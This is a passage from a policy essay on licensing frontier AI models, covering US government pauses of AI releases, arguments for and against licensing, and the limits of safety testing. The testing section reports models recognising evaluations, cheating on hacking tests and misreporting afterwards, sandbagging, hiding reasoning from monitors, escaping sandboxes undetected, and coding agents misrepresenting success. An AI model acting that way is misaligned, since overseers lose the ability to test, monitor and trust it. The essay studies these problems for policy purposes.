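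This makes it hard to call the system voluntary. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, describes it as an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one. Neither label fits the CAISI agreements or the accord very well, since companies can ignore a bad test result and face no penalty if an auditor is late. But both labels fit the events of June. Officials say Anthropic turned down a request to pause, and it then received an order. OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, just after seeing what could happen to a company that refused.

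### Secret criteria and no appeal

Anthropic's letter gave no details of the government's concern, and the settlement that ended the dispute set no public standard for when the government would act again. The Center for Data Innovation argues that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if their openness leads to a recall. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on developers submitting their models for review early.

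An early review didn't protect Fable 5 either. The think tank CEPA points out that both the US and UK governments examined it before launch. A licensing office could also reverse its approval of a model, but a law like the FRONTIER Act would require it to give reasons.

The need for secrecy explains only some of this. The NSA has good reason to hide the tasks it uses to measure hacking ability, but much less reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take, or whether the developer gets written reasons and a chance to reply. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its export control list. All developers would then know whether their models met the thresholds, and Congress would not need to act first.

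A government request can be harder to contest than a formal order, which a company can challenge in court. When a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there may be no order for a judge to review. Customers who were never added to the approved list may have no way to object at all.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The MONITOR Act is one attempt at such a process. A statutory process could be as fast as a private letter, because a law could let officials stop a model the same evening and then give them a few days to explain why.

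### Pledges without penalties

Speaking to AFP, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke the accord. He also thought companies couldn't simply ignore it while calls for regulation were growing. All six companies know that if one of them missed the auditor deadline, Congress would have a good argument for making audits compulsory.

That pressure works best on promises the public can check. Reporters can find out whether Meta has hired an auditor by December 31, but they can't easily find out whether the auditor saw the most dangerous model. Consumer protection law might help a little, since a company that lied about its safety checks could be sued for deceiving customers, but it would do nothing about a company that truthfully reported a shallow audit.

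### Who gets approved

Officials who choose a model's first users can also choose which companies profit from it. Critics told *Fortune* that without criteria or an appeal, the government could keep a company out of the market for any reason. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and they were still in court over the label when the June letter arrived. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

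None of this proves favoritism. The administration also held back OpenAI's model, and it says it asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. But because the administration hasn't published its criteria, it can't show that it applied them equally.

Security is a valid reason to give some users access before others, and the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. But Anthropic's program for defenders also had members abroad, and anyone not on Commerce's list had to wait for the controls to end. American power companies and hospitals depend on software maintained by people in other countries, so denying those people access leaves some American systems exposed for longer.

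## The case against requiring permission in advance

A licensing law could give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, which Anthropic didn't get in June. Opponents think that would improve the procedure but leave the main problem, which is that the government would still decide who may build or release a general-purpose technology. They expect it to decide slowly, to protect companies that already have licenses, and to miss the people it most needs to stop. Most of them still want AI regulated, but through rules that don't make developers wait for approval.

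### Falling costs and enforcement

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against licensing in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that criminals would train models without a license. To catch them, the government would have to make data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller users in more countries.

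Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open models when Kapoor and Narayanan were writing, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they cite, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they estimate less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

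They conclude that a license would delay the danger by a few years at most. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today, and the government can no longer police it once it costs $1 million. At the rate in the image-recognition example, the cost would take about 13 years to fall that far. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) expects costs to fall about tenfold a year, which would shorten the time to three years.

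Falcon is weak evidence against the licenses that supporters now propose. Even at maximum rated speed, the chips used to train it could have done only about 6 × 10²³ operations in 60 days, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models may be more feasible, but they think it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied, including foreign ones. Lawfare notes that the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the US government restricted Fable 5.

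### Lessons from radio licenses

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he calls AI licensing impractical and anti-competitive. Broadcast licenses originally required holders to promote fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got many of those duties weakened or removed while keeping its exclusive rights. Licensing also didn't stop people from broadcasting without a license. The FCC closed one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects people to build "pirate AI" on free open models.

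Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to exclude someone. But any number of developers can release safe models, so an AI license could go to everyone who passes a safety test, like a driver's license. License holders would then benefit from licensing only if the test was too slow or expensive for newcomers.

Wheeler supports the rest of Sam Altman's 2023 proposal, which called for safety standards and an agency to enforce them. He wants the standards to cover a product's effects and to apply to everyone. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet FCC limits, but the agency didn't tell its maker how to design it. This is an awkward example for an opponent of licensing, because companies generally can't sell such devices until they show that they comply.

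### Risk depends on use

A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model where the hospital's network is weak. The harm depends on who asks and what they do with the answer, so many opponents of requiring permission in advance want the law to target what people do with AI. Wheeler points out that fraud and discrimination are already illegal, whatever tools people use.

To license a model, the government must also define what counts as that model. Ball notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly and that future models may keep learning after release. A licensing office that reviewed every update would delay security fixes, but reviewing only a few could leave the public using a model quite different from the one the office had approved.

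The difficulty of defining a model is one of Ball's reasons for regulating companies instead of models. A license can also apply to a company, so this difficulty is a good objection to licensing each release but a poor one to licensing developers.

### Too much power in too few places

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of advanced AI. If thousands of apps run on the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. If most employers screen résumés with the same model, they may all turn down the same applicant. Those few companies would also largely decide what chatbots can say. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have many companies, universities and nonprofits build and test leading models.

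AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and health care providers, and Ball also worries that a central regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They could press it to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle these conflicts openly.

Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. The Fable 5 shutdown illustrates the problem, but it happened without a licensing law, and such a law might have restrained officials.

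### Whether compliance costs protect the largest firms

No American AI license exists, so nobody has measured how one would affect competition, but the size thresholds in recent laws and bills allow a rough test. Suppose a license cost $10 million a year in testing, lawyers and staff, about ten times Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for a moderate audit.

| Smallest company covered | Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | As a share of AI spending |
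|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit rule | $500 million | 2% | No spending test |
| H.R. 9925, "large" developer | $17 million | 60% | 3% |
| H.R. 9925, "very large" developer | $1.7 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The figures for H.R. 9925 are yearly averages of its three-year thresholds. As opponents say, the cost would be a much heavier burden for smaller developers. But even the smallest "large" developer spends over $300 million a year on AI, and its investors probably wouldn't give up because of an extra 3% in costs.

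Delay could do more damage. That developer spends about $28 million a month on AI, and it may have nothing else to sell while it waits for approval, whereas an established rival can keep selling last year's model. Slow licensing would therefore favor incumbents even if the license were free.

The market is also concentrated without a licensing requirement. There are only about five frontier labs, and Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two-thirds. The price of computing power already keeps most companies out. China's pre-release review still allowed hundreds of services, though several can run on the same underlying model.

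Supporters of licensing reply that they want to cover only a few developers. A startup that builds a medical app on a licensed model would not need its own license. This reply holds only if Congress keeps coverage narrow. Under a fixed compute threshold, smaller companies would need licenses as chips got cheaper, which is a good reason to add a spending test like the one in H.R. 9925.

### Software as speech

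In the United States, a court might also strike down a licensing law under the First Amendment. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts rarely accept one.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department said he needed an export license to share the program or a paper describing it, and refused him one for either. A district court and then an appeals court sided with Bernstein, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled before they ruled. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

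Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally doesn't, because people can't read weights and don't use them to communicate, and weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, answers that nobody can read the raw data on a CD either. He compares a language model to an edited collection of other people's writing, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

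Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is just as unsettled. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* bases its argument on the public's right to receive information. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech, and that the parties then settled.

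Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think licensing is sound policy and expect it to survive in court even if models count as speech. Courts have upheld several limits on software because those limits targeted what the software did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. A rule against text that explains how to make a biological weapon would be harder to defend because it targets content. The government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The Supreme Court accepted national security as such an interest in 2010, when it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack.

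If a court treats the license as a restraint on speech and does not find it content-neutral, Mark and Scher expect four requirements: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. The last would weaken licensing the most. A court could stop the government from making developers prove that their models are safe, or from treating a missed deadline as a refusal. The resulting rules would be close to those in H.R. 9925. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any license for weights, whether or not weights count as speech.

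### Four ways to protect a hospital

Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. The code locks the patient records, and the hospital cancels surgery for a week and loses $40 million.

**Rules on uses.** The law already bans the break-in, and the threat of prison might deter the criminal. After an attack, the police can look for the criminal, who may be abroad. The developer may have no duty to do anything. Ball supports enforcing such laws but doubts that they are enough. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, and the developer would have little obligation to prevent more. Some laws on uses also require businesses to assess the risks of AI they use in sensitive areas before any harm occurs. Ball thinks these laws can spread paperwork through the whole economy.

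A developer that could be sued has a reason to block hacking requests. An insurer that might have to pay the claim also has a reason to check the developer's safeguards and charge careless developers more. A hospital that sued after being hacked with a model's help would typically have to prove that the developer had not taken reasonable care and could have foreseen this kind of misuse.

Ball expects this to work badly. Most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts set few precedents. Only about half the money awarded reaches victims, which would leave the hospital with around $20 million. A federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. Insurers may also stop offering coverage, as they did for some makers of vaccines and airplanes in the 1980s because liability was uncertain.

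Ball adds that Americans can't sue a phone or power company because a customer misused its service. But a power company can't tell whether a customer is using electricity to hack a hospital, while an AI developer that hosts its own model can often see the request and refuse it.

Under transparency and incident-reporting rules, the developer publishes its safeguards and its tests of the model's hacking abilities before an attack on a hospital, so hospitals and their software suppliers have some idea what to prepare for. After an attack, the developer reports it and officials warn other hospitals, which helps them but not the first victim. California, New York and Illinois have chosen this approach, and most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

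The government invests in defenses by helping the hospital fix its software, separate its systems and keep offline backups. If an attacker still gets in, the hospital restores its records and might lose a day instead of a week. These defenses work whether the attacker used a licensed model, a stolen one or a foreign one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make such resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. In a 2026 follow-up also published by the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call efforts to stop the spread of AI brittle because those efforts rely on "a single chokepoint".

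They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because action against AI companies is easier to justify than action across society. Defenders can be slow even when they get help, as open-source maintainers were in patching the bugs that Anthropic reported.

### Ball's private governance plan

Ball wants safety checks before harm occurs, but without giving the government a veto over models. Under his plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body writes its own standards. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which audits the developer every year and certifies that it meets the standards. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for negligence or similar wrongs. Joining is voluntary, but a developer that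 stays out can still be sued over such harms.

Before the attack on the hospital, a certifier might have made the developer test its safeguards against hackers and watch for users trying to break into networks. Afterwards, the hospital could sue a certified developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Otherwise, it would have to bear the $40 million loss or recover the money from the criminal. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those under $500 million, but this hospital's loss would still fall below that limit. The protection wouldn't cover a developer whose own agents broke into another company during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

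Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. But with so few frontier labs, several might share a certifier. The commission might then hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

### Independent verification organizations

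Ball's private bodies closely resemble the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in California's law and several federal bills. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) identifies Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his plan, as the source of California's IVO bill. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, courts would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care.

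The final law dropped that presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Without the legal protection, developers have less reason to hire an IVO voluntarily. California has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs, which must address expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may take money from the developer it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step toward more required audits.

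Ball designed IVOs as a private alternative to a central regulator, but under the MONITOR Act they would do the testing for a licensing office.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A hospital can recover from an attack, and other hospitals can learn from it. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, an incident report or a lawsuit would come too late for many of the victims. Mark and Scher warn that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher fear that people might not get a second chance against an AI system more intelligent than humans.

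Opponents can reply that a license would fail in the same situation if even one capable developer ignored it, while vaccines and disease monitoring would help against a pathogen from any source. This is a strong argument for building those defenses, but building them takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that licensing might gain a few years. A license could save many lives if governments used those years to prepare, but it might only postpone the disaster if they kept neglecting defenses.

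## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough to pass

Requiring a license gains useful time only if the licensing office refuses the right models. To do that, the office has to decide from test results whether a model passes. Developers have to make the same decision before they widen a staged release, as do auditors before they certify a company.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

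A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, such as break into a simulated network. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave, such as whether it stays within its permissions when a shortcut would be easier. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the protections around the model.

A model can look dangerous on one kind of test and reassuring on another. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level for hacking. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra also resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23%. The argument for releasing it therefore depended on the propensity and safeguard results.

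Even very good safeguard results are hard to turn into a pass or a fail. At a resistance rate of 99.79%, about two in a thousand attempts would succeed. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A safeguard that takes experts several hours to break will deter a casual user but not a determined team, so whether it passes depends on whom it is meant to stop.

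### Abilities that a test doesn't find

A model that fails a capability test may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, allowed too little time or left out a tool that a criminal would have. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Questions that brought out this ability very well in one model could produce results little better than chance in another. An evaluator who had used only the wrong questions would have concluded that some models barely had the ability.

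A model's success on a test is usually stronger evidence than a failure, since a working attack proves that the model can produce one. But the model may have cheated, which can make it look more capable than it is. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI staff read the transcripts to rule out cheating, but this takes time that evaluators often don't have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing power.

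Propensity tests, like small trial releases, can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of similar runs. Showing with the same confidence that it misbehaves less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without misbehavior. Either result would apply only to situations like those in the test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

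### A gate for 1,000 models

Suppose 1,000 models come up for review and 50 of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and miss five dangerous ones. Only about a third of the flagged models would be dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. A flag therefore justifies examining a model more closely, but is weak grounds for banning it.

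Now suppose that some dangerous models recognize the test and behave well until it is over, so the test catches only 50% of dangerous models.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 5 | 25 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Models flagged | 140 | 120 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 32% | 21% |

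The licensing office would see only that the number of flagged models had fallen from 140 to 120. It could easily conclude that developers were building safer models, when five times as many dangerous models were passing as before.

A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it also caught 90% of dangerous models, only one dangerous model in 100 would pass both, although one or both tests would flag about 180 safe models. But a model that passed the first test by recognizing it as a test would probably recognize the second one too.

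### How low the risk has to be

Whether a 0.6% chance of danger is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its test results. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a safe model and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, since the delay is a loss only if the model was safe. Release is the better choice when

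*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* < *D*/(*H* + *D*).

Suppose that delaying a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one does $100 billion in harm. The office should then release any model with less than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, which includes a model that passed the 90% test but not one that passed the 50% test. If the harm would be $10 trillion, the limit drops to about 0.01%, and the office should release neither. The test would have to catch more than 99.8% of dangerous models for a model that passed it to fall below that limit.

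An imperfect test can be good enough for ordinary harms but nearly useless for catastrophes. Staged release helps by lowering *H*, the possible harm. If giving a model only to vetted users cut *H* from $10 trillion to $100 billion, the limit on *p* would go back up to 1%. Restricting access works better against criminals than against a model that might evade human control, since such a model could do harm without a malicious user. Audits at higher assurance levels should catch more of the dangerous models, which lowers *p* for those that pass.

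The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous, and evaluators have no large collection of known dangerous models on which to measure a test's detection rate. People who agree on the rule can still disagree about licensing because they use different estimates. The rule also assumes that a model does no harm while the office holds it back, which is wrong if the developer keeps using the model internally.

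### Models that recognize a test

The drop from 90% to 50% is a made-up example, but models can tell tests from real use better than chance, which could cause such a drop. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

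A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unasked, or behave differently if it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some prompts began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. This cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an evaluator whose test was that obvious would see about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 does otherwise.

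However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test could even make a model look worse than it is, because the model may misbehave when it thinks nothing in the simulation is real.

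Anthropic checks its models' internals for signs that they recognize tests. Its tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a regulator can't tell how far to discount a good result.

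At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a frontier model's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable. If a licensing law put the burden of proof on the developer, the lack of a verdict would keep the model off the market.

Researchers have two partial remedies for models that behave differently when tested. The first is to change the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Most outside evaluators lack the access this requires. The second is to study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding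 sessions, in which the models had no test to recognize. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. But this kind of evidence is available only after people start using the model, which is one reason to start with a small release.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognizes a capability test could also hide what it can do. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform without being detected when told to evade the company's monitors.

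OpenAI asked Astra to hide an ability in this test, so the result doesn't show that Astra has ever done so unprompted. But it does weaken the reassurance from 2025. If evaluators can't catch a model that sandbags on request, they would probably also miss one that sandbags unprompted, so their failure to find such a model is now weaker evidence that none exists.

### When evaluators disagree

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated and found that newer models did far less of this.

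Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test. Of the 1,000 models, fewer may be dangerous, or the test may be catching a smaller share of the dangerous ones. Both would produce the same improvement in the results. A licensing office that accepted Anthropic's explanation would have a reason to approve the newer models, but it would have learned very little about them if UK AISI's worry is right.

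A second opinion therefore won't always settle whether a model should pass. It works well when evaluators disagree about a fact they can check, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds, but less well here, because both organizations already accept the same observations.

### Reasoning that monitors can't see

Evaluators can sometimes find out why a model behaved well by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over this text as reassuring. By September, there was much less reason for reassurance. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for its predecessor.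 UK AISI's independent review also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, according to The Stack.

In May, UK AISI warned that oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened. On December 2, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that it was eroding. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives details of three experiments.

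One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would not reveal any of that thinking.

In another experiment, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

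The last experiment had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. UK AISI tested a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

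Researchers had asked for the evasion, and 凤凰网 notes that UK AISI gave no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in normal use. The institute still finds monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Hidden reasoning matters for testing as well as for monitoring after release. In one prerelease test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and researchers could count those runs only because the model left some sign that it had done so. If a future model recognized tests silently, its transcripts could look the same as those of a model that always behaves well.

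### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, some developers and evaluators want to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. Its author starts with a claim, such as "our staff can safely use this model for research", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The author may argue that the model can't do serious harm, or that it could but safeguards would stop it. For a model with Critical hacking abilities, like Astra, only the second argument is possible.

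OpenAI began calling for safety cases after pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says it has introduced them, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also describes safeguards that a safety case could rely on. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

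Suppose a developer argues that a model tries to escape once in 10,000 tasks, that containment stops 99% of these attempts, and that a monitor catches 90% of the rest in time for staff to act. If these figures are right, one task in 10 million ends in an undetected escape. A company that runs 10 million tasks a month should expect about one a month, which a reviewer might well consider too many. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches attempts that beat containment as often as it would catch any others. If a model skilled enough to get past containment can always fool the monitor too, the company should expect ten a month, and the ability to stop a job in 35 seconds would help only after someone had noticed a problem.

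Writing the argument out like this shows a reviewer which claims matter most and makes new evidence easier to use. For instance, after UK AISI's December results, a reviewer could ask the developer to remeasure the monitor's 90% figure with a more recent model. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside developers and test such claims one at a time. They list six claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect a model running without authorization, and that they are trustworthy. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

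A safety case still depends on the tests behind it. If a model behaved well only because it recognized the tests, the argument can be logical and still reach the wrong conclusion. The safety case's author also has to think of every important way the model could cause harm, and the model has to stay the same after testing. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current testing relies on developers freezing a model before they evaluate it.

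OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. Even with a rigorous case, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In the $10 trillion example, the developer would have to show that the chance of danger was below one in 10,000. Current tests and monitors can't establish a probability that low, because models may recognize the tests and can sometimes evade the monitors.

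## What drug approval shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has to approve or reject products based on imperfect tests. Since 1938 it has decided whether companies may sell new drugs, and economists have argued for half a century about whether it is too strict.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before it gives the drug to people, it sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first trial, and a separate ethics board reviews the plan. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials usually have three phases, described in *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

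| Phase | People | Length | Main questions | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 52% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | Does it work, and what are the side effects? | 29% |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Does it still work, and do other harms appear? | 58% |

In industry figures for 2011 to 2020, about eight of every 100 drugs that entered phase 1 reached the market. The FDA approved about nine in ten of the drugs that got as far as an application.

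During the final review, FDA staff examine the trial data and may inspect the company's records and sites or consult a committee of outside experts. They approve the drug for a stated use or ask for more evidence. After approval, the FDA collects reports of harm and can add warnings or recall the drug.

A drug trial with 3,000 people can miss a rare harm, as can a small trial release of an AI model. Monitoring after sale is therefore essential, but hard to speed up. Congress gave the FDA stronger monitoring powers in 2007. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found that the overall time to the first safety action stayed about the same, although some actions came earlier.

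### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early treatment for infections, in a toxic solvent that nobody had tested. The medicine killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to reject the drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling it.

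Doctors in many countries later prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the worldwide toll at 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths, and 20,000 children with deformities. The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had already received it for experimental use, which the government barely regulated.

Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA power to change or stop a trial. It also made companies prove that a drug worked, and removed the 180-day limit, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had run out of time. Supporters of AI licensing want the same rule for frontier models.

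In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law would have done little to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and has led to deaths ever since by keeping good drugs from patients. They have a point about the requirement to prove effectiveness, since the FDA had already refused to approve thalidomide on safety grounds. But the law's new controls on trials did address the way the drug had reached Americans.

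### Drugs that never reached the market

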